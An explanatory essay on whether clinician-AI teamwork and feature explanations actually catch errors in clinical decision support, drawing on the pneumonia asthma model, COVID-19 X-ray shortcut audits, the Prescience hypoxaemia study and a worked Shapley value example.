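# Human-AI teaming and feature explanations as safeguards in clinical decision support

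## How teamwork and explanations are meant to make clinical AI safer

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, an estimate of risk or a suggested treatment. Many current systems use machine learning, in which a program called a model adjusts itself to many past cases until it can predict a new case's outcome or the label a doctor would give it. These systems are sometimes wrong, and the people who build, buy and regulate them usually count on two safeguards. A clinician works with the system and makes the final decision, and the software shows which parts of its input led to the advice, so that the clinician can catch mistakes.

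Intensive care staff, for example, routinely have to decide when to remove the breathing tube from the windpipe of a patient on a ventilator. Removing it too early or too late can harm the patient, and published rates of having to put it back range from 3 percent to more than 30 percent. *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that advises on this decision. It uses 25 features, or pieces of input, including age, heart rate, blood acidity and the ventilator's settings, to estimate the probability that the patient is not ready for the tube to come out. For one 78-year-old woman the output was 0.93, above the cut-off of 0.5, so the model in effect advised leaving the tube in. For a single prediction, a bar chart ranks the features by how strongly each pushed the output up or down.

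Jia and colleagues want explanations to help clinicians accept the software's advice when it is right, and notice and reject it when it is wrong. Regulators often treat this kind of software as low-risk because a human makes the final decision. Evaluators often test the software by itself, assuming that a good enough model will also improve the doctor's performance.

### How the advice goes wrong

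A model can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) gives the example of a lung cancer model that bases its diagnosis on an artefact outside the lung. Such a model can score well on scans from the hospital that supplied its training data but fail on scans without the artefact.

The data may also reflect faults in the care that produced them. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, point to historical discrimination in medical records and to groups of patients whom the records barely cover. They add that developers mostly train models to imitate doctors' decisions, so a model can learn doctors' misdiagnoses too.

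Clinical AI can also perform worse with new populations, institutions and data, a familiar problem in the field listed by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Sepsis, in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection, illustrates why, because many observations from adults do not carry over to children.

Some errors can occur even when the data have no defects. Sokol and colleagues imagine two patients, one recovering and one declining, whose measurements are identical at one moment. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both, although one patient could go home and the other will soon need critical care.

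### Who sees what, and in what order

A human-AI team is a clinician and an AI system working on the same decisions, with set rules for who sees what, in what order, and who decides. In the simplest arrangement, the AI's advice appears together with the case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) call this concurrent advice in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. In the sequential arrangement, the clinician records a decision before seeing the advice and may then revise it. The extra step is usually meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one learns first.

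Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Some saw the AI's output at once, and the others only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed a provisional answer when the AI contradicted it, and they found the tool less useful, though they did not take longer. Deciding first therefore reduced over-reliance, or following wrong AI advice, but increased under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its output from the start gained only marginally because they also followed its mistakes. Anchoring was minimal for life-threatening findings.

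Other arrangements change how many people look at a case. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI can replace one of them as the second reader, and when it disagrees with the remaining radiologist, another specialist usually decides. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) found this to be the most common design among the studies it reviewed. The AI can also serve as a safety net. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and senior readers then looked again at cases that only the AI had flagged.

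In triage, the AI sorts cases by risk. It may clear cases with very low scores without any human reading, or send low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two. In abstention, also called deferral, the AI withholds its output on some cases and leaves them to the clinician. In screening, this usually means the AI decides the cases it is confident are normal or abnormal, and people read the rest.

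An explanation can help only when a clinician reads the case, so the way work is divided between clinician and AI limits what explanations can do. If triage clears a mammogram that shows a cancer, for example, a heat map cannot help. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, two prominent researchers in medical AI, nevertheless argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial, which the Radiological Society of North America summarised in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). They propose that the AI prepare the case before the radiologist interprets it, that the radiologist interpret it and the AI write the report, or that each take different cases. They object that when the work is shared, radiologists sometimes disregard the AI and sometimes rely on it too much, with no reliable way to tell when to trust it.

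### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation covers how the model works in general. Clinicians at the bedside mostly see local explanations.

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to one output of a model. The bar chart for the ventilated patient is an example. Many such charts use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. For an image, the attribution is a heat map that colours the regions that influenced the output. These maps are often computed with a method called Grad-CAM.

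Example-based explanations show similar, contrasting or altered cases instead of scoring features. An altered case, or counterfactual, shows what would have to differ for the advice to change. For the 78-year-old woman, the output would have dropped from 0.93 to 0.17 if, among other changes, she had needed 40 percent oxygen instead of 100 percent and had completed a trial of breathing on her own. Jia and colleagues consider this an advantage over the bar chart, which lets a doctor check that the model used sensible features but makes it hard to tell exactly how they moved the prediction.

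Some tools attach a written rationale to their advice. Others approximate a complicated model with a simple one that a person can read. Some developers instead build a glass-box model, such as a short set of weighted rules, which needs no separate explanation. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, note that users can trace every prediction of such a model from start to finish, so it provides both local and global explanations.

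### From an error to a better decision

An explanation works as a safeguard only if several things happen after the AI gives wrong advice. The explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computed, and it must show the fault. The clinician must then look at it, recognise the fault, override the advice and make a better decision than the one the AI proposed. Any of these six steps can fail. If each had an 80% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

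An explanation may not be faithful to the model when a separate method produces it afterwards, because such methods only approximate the model. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing earlier research, that these methods often give conflicting explanations of the same model and the same case. The clinician must then judge the explanation as well as the advice. Fok thinks that people worry too much about faithfulness, and that for a single decision, what matters is whether the explanation lets a person verify the answer. If an AI draws a path out of a maze, for example, anyone can check the path, however the AI found it. This argument is persuasive when the answer can be checked this way, but when the fault lies in how the model reached its answer, as it does with a shortcut, an unfaithful explanation may hide that fault from the clinician.

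Even a faithful explanation may not reveal an error. The AI may make a bad decision for a credible reason, which Fok calls "plausible but wrong." The ventilator model might give too much weight to a particular patient's oxygen level, and the chart would list oxygen level near the top, where a doctor would expect it. Missing information is a worse problem because attribution can only score features that the model received. The two patients with identical measurements would get identical charts, since their recent course was not among those features.

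Fok also collected 29 experimental comparisons to see when explanations lead to complementarity, where the team does better than either the human or the AI alone. In five, which used mazes and question answering, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementarity. Three others also showed it, but the teams did just as well when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining 21, including most of the feature attribution studies and the one on treating sepsis, showed no complementarity.

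Next, the clinician has to look at the explanation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake it produces. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. When a warning system gives no alert, there may be no explanation to look at.

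Checking also takes effort. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier experiments that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier than blind acceptance, and that people otherwise fall back on rules of thumb. A chart with 25 bars may not be easy to check. Jia and colleagues cite research in which radiologists based their judgements on two to six cues and pathologists on one to four, and in which irrelevant information made experts' decisions worse.

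Recognising the fault requires knowledge of the task, and novices are generally worse at detecting errors. An explanation can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles in three stages. Participants solved 37.0 percent alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after then seeing an explanation, which was no real change. Their confidence stayed flat when the answer appeared and rose only with the explanation. The group was small and the participants were not clinicians, but an explanation that has this effect is an unpromising safeguard.

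Clinicians do not always override AI recommendations they are suspicious of. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a vignette study, an experiment in which clinicians make decisions about written or recorded cases rather than their own patients. The participants, most of them nurses, reported trusting the wrong recommendations less than the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

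Finally, the override has to improve the decision. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. With a dozen possible diagnoses or a range of doses, the clinician has to solve the case from the beginning and may reach a different wrong answer. The AI's advice can also be correct while its explanation looks absurd, which Fok calls "right for the wrong reason". A clinician who judges the advice by that explanation will reject a correct answer.

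### Average accuracy and caught errors

Clinicians catch some errors without any explanation, from their own knowledge of the patient. To judge an explanation, one therefore has to compare decisions made with it against decisions made with the advice alone, and to do so separately for the cases where the AI is right and the cases where it is wrong. A short formula connects the two groups:

A = p·r + (1 − p)·w

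Here A is the share of all cases that the clinician decides correctly with the AI's help, and p is the AI's accuracy. r is the share of cases the clinician decides correctly when the AI is right, and w is the share the clinician decides correctly when it is wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overriding.

Suppose a clinician sees 100 cases and the AI is right on 80 of them, so p = 0.8. With the advice alone, r is 90 percent and w is 40 percent. Adding an explanation raises r to 95 percent and lowers w to 30 percent.

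| | Correct when the AI is right (80 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Correct in all | Errors on the AI's 20 wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 72 | 8 | 80 | 12 |
| Advice with explanation | 76 | 6 | 82 | 14 |

This explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 80 to 82, but as a safeguard it makes things worse, because the clinician now goes wrong on 14 of the 20 cases the AI gets wrong, up from 12. It would still look like a success in a trial that measured only overall accuracy. An explanation can improve average accuracy without helping clinicians catch errors, simply because they follow a fairly good AI more often.

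The average gain also depends on p. This explanation adds 5 points to r and subtracts 10 from w, so it raises the total only when 5p is greater than 10(1 − p), meaning the AI is right in more than two-thirds of cases. If the system is moved to a hospital with unfamiliar patients and p falls to 0.5, with r and w as before, the explanation lowers the total from 65 correct decisions in 100 to 62.5.

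Complementarity does not settle the matter either. Subtracting p from both sides of the formula gives the team's advantage over the AI alone:

A − p = (1 − p)·w − p·(1 − r)

The first term on the right is the number of AI errors the clinician corrects, and the second is the number of correct AI answers the clinician changes to wrong ones. With the advice alone, the clinician corrects 8 errors and introduces 8, so the team scores the same as the AI. With the explanation, the clinician corrects 6 and introduces 4, so the team beats the AI by 2 despite catching fewer of its errors. If the clinician would have scored below 82 without help, this is complementarity in the full sense. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes this from augmentation, in which the AI only improves on the human's unaided performance.

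Schoeffer and colleagues give an extreme example with two imaginary explanations for an AI that is right 70 percent of the time. Both raise the accuracy of final decisions from 50 to 60 percent. The first makes people follow the AI less often, but they override all of its wrong recommendations. The second makes them follow it 90 percent of the time, and they override none of the wrong ones.

Real experiments fall between these extremes. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI that was right on 75 percent of them. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate on average, but they did so by making people more willing to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Written explanations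 from a language model raised r from 62.5 to 89.2 percent and w from 27.5 to 47.5 percent, which increased overall accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 percent, as the formula requires. People still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors, but the results show that r and w can rise together, at least where a reader can follow an argument and test it line by line.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the correct diagnosis in 62.5 percent of cases when the AI suggested it and in 40.0 percent when the AI was wrong. At those rates, clinicians using the AI would be less accurate than the AI alone once the AI's own accuracy passed about 52 percent. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes the clinical literature as showing that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily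 help them tell right advice from wrong.

Fok objects to blaming people for following advice that turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and the AI 99.999 percent, relying on the AI is sensible even though it will occasionally lead to a bad result. Fok would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is expected to do better than the human. That standard is fair for judging a clinician but less suitable for judging a safeguard, because a safeguard is meant to protect patients when the AI is wrong, and w is the figure that matters for them.

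### Auditing, persuading and checking

Much of the enthusiasm for explanations comes from uses other than checking a single decision, such as auditing. A developer or hospital can review the explanations of many predictions, without a patient waiting, and look for patterns such as a model that keeps responding to something outside the lung. If they find a problem, they can repair or withdraw the model. An audit that finds such a shortcut protects patients even if no clinician could have spotted it on one image. The faithfulness of the explanations matters a great deal in this work. Fok thinks explanations may be better suited to auditing than to decisions about individual cases.

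Explanations are also used to persuade clinicians to adopt a system, and the law imposes separate duties to explain and oversee. Röber and colleagues describe explanation as a way to get AI into clinical practice, where a lack of transparency has slowed its adoption. Their interviews with 11 Dutch clinicians suggest that this can backfire, because the simplicity that researchers like in feature scores may make the scores seem unbelievable. When persuasion works, it tends to raise r. Fok considers this legitimate in settings where rules require a human decision but the AI judges better, since explanations that increase trust can bring the team up to the AI's level. But that trust doesn't help when the AI is wrong, and it may lower w.

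Institutions also often measure acceptance. At Geneva University Hospitals, Bjelogrlic and colleagues held six workshops with clinicians, patients, students and others, and asked how much transparency each would need before accepting a given use of AI. The most critical requirement was human review of automated decisions, chosen by 84 percent of participants. The workshops did not test whether reviewers catch errors, and the researchers call for randomised trials to test whether the added transparency benefits patients.

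## A pneumonia risk model that treated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for those patients, safer. The most accurate models were neural networks, but nobody could follow their calculations. Another method produced plain if-then rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

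Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia did die less often than average, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. The rule correctly predicted what would happen under the usual care, but the researchers wanted to use the prediction to decide who would get that care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent patients with asthma home as low-risk, withholding the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

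Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so the asthma rule agreed with their outcomes too.

The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in a neural network, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients. But they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression, a less accurate method that gives each feature one fixed weight and adds up the results. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see that weight and change it.

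### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets with a generalised additive model. This kind of model also adds up the effects of separate features, but it replaces each fixed weight with a curve. Their version includes some pairs of features as well:

log(q / (1 − q)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here q is the patient's probability of dying, and the left side, the log odds, is the patient's risk score. The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured grid for two features together.

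The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom died, and included 46 features for each patient. The training program first fits a curve for each feature, then looks for pairs of features that explain some of what the curves don't. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brought the model to 56 terms. One pair was age and cancer. Risk normally rises with age, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest.

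The height of a curve at the patient's value on the horizontal axis is the amount that feature adds to the risk score, with negative heights lowering the score. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until 50, reaches zero at around 70, and climbs to +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. The model adds up these heights to calculate the score, so a chart of them shows each feature's contribution exactly. Shapley values have to divide up the output of a model that may not have a separate part for each feature.

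This example uses an 82-year-old with asthma whose other terms sum to zero. The baseline score of −2.20 corresponds to a 10 percent risk of death, and the formula q = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts any score to a probability. The age value below comes from the published curve, but the asthma values are invented for illustration.

| | Asthma as learned | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
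| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Risk score | −2.30 | −2.00 | −1.70 |
| Probability of death | 9.1% | 11.9% | 15.4% |

If the hospital admitted everyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent, it would send this patient home using the original model and admit them using either edited model.

The table also shows that a modeller can edit a curve by deleting it, which treats patients with asthma like everyone else, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a curve does not push the predictions up or down overall, because the training program centres every curve on an average of zero. If the curve is redrawn, the clinician has to say which way it should go and roughly how far, because so few patients with asthma went without intensive care that the data can hardly settle this. Caruana and colleagues report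 no trial of an edited model on patients, so the case shows that experts could find and remove a dangerous pattern, but not how many patients this would help.

The curves also revealed a fault in the records. The heart rate curve was flat from 40 to 120, and when the researchers investigated, they found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero.

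### What readability cost in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also tried predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
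|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs matched or beat the less readable methods on both tasks. The comparison did not include neural networks, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, reports that the additive model was as accurate on the pneumonia data as the best networks from the 1990s. The networks had beaten logistic regression by a much wider margin, 0.86 to 0.77, on another of the project's data sets, and the 2015 paper does not test the additive model on that data set.

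In the second task, each patient had 3,956 features and the model grew to more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to examine carefully. The researchers instead showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Reading these local explanations is a much weaker check than going through all 56 terms of the pneumonia model.

### Auditing a model that has no curves

A neural network that classifies X-rays has no curves to read, so an auditor has to probe it from outside. In 2020 many researchers published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data explained these results. The X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from one collection and those of patients without it from another, so a network could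 score well just by learning to tell the collections apart.

Most research groups had published directions for building their networks but not the networks themselves. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the auditors therefore built hundreds of similar models. One data set combined 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital, all without COVID-19, with 408 COVID-positive X-rays taken mostly from journal figures and websites. A second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, and the auditors expected it to contain fewer shortcuts.

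DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each data set and tested them on both. Both sets of networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same source, but 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other source. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance on images from other hospitals. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, did no better.

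Heat maps suggested that the networks sometimes used the lungs, but also the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, its corners and the diaphragm. To test this, the auditors swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50 percent. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect.

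DeGrave and colleagues also trained a different kind of network to redraw healthy X-rays to look like COVID-19 ones, and COVID-19 X-rays to look healthy. It changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, so the images did contain real signs of disease, but it also changed the markers and the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the classifiers' performance.

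Testing at another hospital would not have been enough to rule out shortcuts in these models. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays, and the difference was similar in both data sets, so a network could rely on it and still do well elsewhere. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that the models were probably used rarely or never in clinical practice, so this audit, too, probably came before much harm could occur.

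### Readable models or explained black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. Heat maps also show only which part of an image a network uses, not how it uses it. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

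Many researchers accept these drawbacks because they believe that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. In criminal justice, for example, three simple rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. Rudin argues that this happens because limited data usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one.

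Finding it can be hard. One approach searches for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1 percent of the training cases to be included. Rudin suggests that the law could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists.

The pneumonia results support Rudin, but the pattern does not hold for every tabular dataset. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) related children's asthma attacks to air pollution, temperature and other risks, and its readable models were less accurate than neural networks. Images are harder still, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in this area and that nobody has a clear definition of a readable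 image model. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular kind of bird. It was about as accurate as the networks it was built from, but recognising birds is quite different from reading scans. Text poses a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

People can also misread a readable model. Caruana and colleagues warn that people may be tempted to read the correlations in their curves as causes, and that a curve can change when the modeller adds or removes a related feature. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) applies this to the pneumonia model. If the modellers retrained it with a feature that was closely tied to asthma and accounted for the patients' earlier treatment, the asthma term would probably switch to raising the risk. Two accurate, readable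 models would then assign asthma opposite effects on risk. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn medicine from the curves, but less of one for an auditor, who needs to know what this particular model will predict for the next patient. For auditing, Rudin's case is convincing wherever the input is a table of clinical measurements, and a developer loses little by trying a readable model first.

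### Why the asthma audit worked

The experts who found the asthma rule had time to think about it and saw it stated as a rule about everyone with asthma, whereas a clinician at the bedside would see one bar on a chart for one patient. Joseph Janizek, who helped audit the COVID-19 models, told the Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that its problems become clear only over many. In a later vignette study of deliberately biased models, clinicians saw only individual cases.

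The pneumonia team could also change the model before it affected anyone. A successful edit makes the AI's advice right more often (a higher p in the earlier formula), so fewer patients depend on a clinician noticing an error. A bedside explanation does not change how many of the AI's recommendations are wrong.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Asthma stood out because doctors know that it makes pneumonia more dangerous. The additive model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that this, too, was because those patients received earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s team had missed both, even with readable rules and weights, because nobody had thought to question those two features.

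Heat maps can also miss faults that aren't tied to a particular region of an image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that in COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the overall sharpness and contrast of an image indicated the diagnosis. The researchers discovered this by training separate networks to detect differences in those properties, so they had to think of the properties first. Few people would have thought to check for the shortcuts in a study described by Dartmouth Health, in which networks appeared to tell from knee X-rays whether someone drank beer.

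Recent audits of cancer models show how much researchers can learn by testing for a specific shortcut they suspect. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) describes tests on more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. Some models that seemed to recognise a BRAF gene mutation from microscope images were relying on another tumour characteristic that often accompanies it. When the researchers looked only at patients who shared such a characteristic, accuracy fell substantially. For some predictions, the AI scored just over 80 percent, compared with about 75 percent for the tumour grade that pathologists already record.

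*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes having to guess in advance what will go wrong as a basic limit of current audits. Its software, ModelAuditor, asks developers about the clinic where they plan to use a model, then simulates changes that are likely there and reports how far the model's performance drops. This may add to the problems an audit checks for, though the results still depend on what the developers know about the clinic.

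Other methods can detect a shortcut without anyone suspecting a particular one beforehand. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis* (2026) cropped 20-by-20-pixel squares with little or no medical content from images in standard cancer datasets. Networks given only these squares sometimes classified the images as well as, or better than, networks given the whole images. Such a result shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but it does not identify the shortcut or prove that a network trained on whole images uses it.

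Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, automatically search for groups of chest X-rays that a classifier keeps getting wrong and generate a description of what each group has in common. They argue that the usual checks, which compare groups by recorded details such as age or sex, often miss these failures. But this search relies on cases where the prediction differs from the recorded outcome. It would probably have missed the asthma rule, because patients with asthma did die less often in the data.

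## Predicting low blood oxygen during surgery with Shapley values

Researchers at the University of Washington built Prescience to warn anaesthetists during surgery. It predicts hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, in patients under general anaesthetic and lists the features that raised or lowered the risk. Unlike the experts who audited the pneumonia model, an anaesthetist who gets a warning has only a few minutes and one local explanation.

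Hypoxaemia during surgery is associated with cardiac arrest, infections and delirium. A sensor on the patient tracks blood oxygen throughout the operation, but it shows a drop only once it has begun. The University of Washington (2018) reports that anaesthetists told the researchers early on that a prediction would not satisfy them unless they also knew the reason for it.

Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, applied a machine learning model to the records of 53,126 operations at two hospitals. For each moment of an operation, the model received 3,905 features, including the patient's age and weight, words from the diagnosis, drug doses, and readings from the monitors and the ventilator. It added up the outputs of more than a thousand small decision trees, so nobody could tell how it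 reached a prediction by reading it. Before an operation, it predicted whether blood oxygen would fall to 92 percent or lower at any point, and during the operation, it predicted whether this would happen in the next five minutes.

### The test with five anaesthetists

Lundberg and colleagues showed replays of recorded operations to five practising anaesthetists, who estimated how far each patient's risk was above or below normal. Each judged 198 patients before surgery and 523 moments during surgery. One group had Prescience's help on about half of the cases and the other group had it on the rest, so that nobody judged the same case twice. The table gives the results as AUC.

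| | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists clearly did better with help from Prescience, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the explanations. They saw either the prediction with its explanation or neither, so their performance could not be compared with how they would have done with the prediction alone. Since Prescience was much more accurate than the anaesthetists, its risk estimate alone would probably have helped them.

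The team also did worse than Prescience alone, so there was no complementarity. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that when anaesthetists moved their estimate away from Prescience's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. If the explanations helped them notice some bad predictions, the benefit was too small to offset the harm from changing good ones.

The researchers estimated that Prescience could help American anaesthetists anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year. This assumes that they currently anticipate 15 percent of episodes and that the improvement on recorded cases would carry over to live surgery, raising the figure to 30 percent. In its announcement, the university also spoke of preventing those episodes, but said that Prescience was not ready for operating theatres.

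A later trial tested a similar display during real operations. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) covers 89 clinicians at a remote support centre who reviewed the records of 5,071 patients. The clinicians estimated each patient's risk of dying within 30 days and of kidney injury within a week. A random half of the reviews included a machine learning display, which Fritz, King and colleagues (2022) describe in *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*. The display gave each risk as a percentage and listed the features that contributed most, with their Shapley values.

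Clinicians who used the display agreed more with the model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.75 for death and from 0.54 to 0.79 for kidney injury. Their accuracy changed much less. AUC went from 0.780 to 0.793 for death and from 0.688 to 0.734 for kidney injury, and neither change was statistically significant. Only 98 patients died, so the estimate for death is imprecise, and the trial could not rule out a gain of 0.07, which Fritz and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile gain. This trial, too, compared the full display with no help, so it could not isolate the effect of the explanations.

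### Working out a Shapley value by hand

In game theory, Shapley values divide a group's winnings fairly among the players. In a clinical model, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for this patient and a baseline, which is the prediction the model would make without any of the patient's features.

The difficulty is that a feature's effect can depend on what else is known. The Shapley value deals with this by revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the prediction changes when the feature in question appears. For feature i it is

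φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that does not include i. |S| is the number of features in the group, and f(S) is the prediction when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the prediction when i is added to S.

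A hypothetical model predicts hypoxaemia from three features: a high body mass index (BMI), a low tidal volume (the amount of gas the patient exhales per breath), and a low oxygen setting on the anaesthetic machine. Its predictions for one patient are as follows.

| Features known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4% |
| BMI | 8% |
| Tidal volume | 6% |
| Oxygen setting | 6% |
| BMI and tidal volume | 16% |
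| BMI and oxygen setting | 10% |
| Tidal volume and oxygen setting | 8% |
| All three | 18% |

High BMI alone adds 4 points and low tidal volume alone adds 2, but together they add 12, because in this model each makes the other more dangerous. Three features can appear in six orders:

| Order | High BMI | Low tidal volume | Low oxygen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI, volume, oxygen | +4 | +8 | +2 |
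| BMI, oxygen, volume | +4 | +8 | +2 |
| Volume, BMI, oxygen | +10 | +2 | +2 |
| Volume, oxygen, BMI | +10 | +2 | +2 |
| Oxygen, BMI, volume | +4 | +8 | +2 |
| Oxygen, volume, BMI | +10 | +2 | +2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+7** | **+5** | **+2** |

The formula is a shorter way to get the same answer. For BMI it is ⅓ × (8 − 4) + ⅙ × (16 − 6) + ⅙ × (10 − 6) + ⅓ × (18 − 8) = 7. The three values add up to 14, the difference between the baseline of 4 percent and the patient's 18 percent. BMI and tidal volume each get half of the 6 extra points they produce together.

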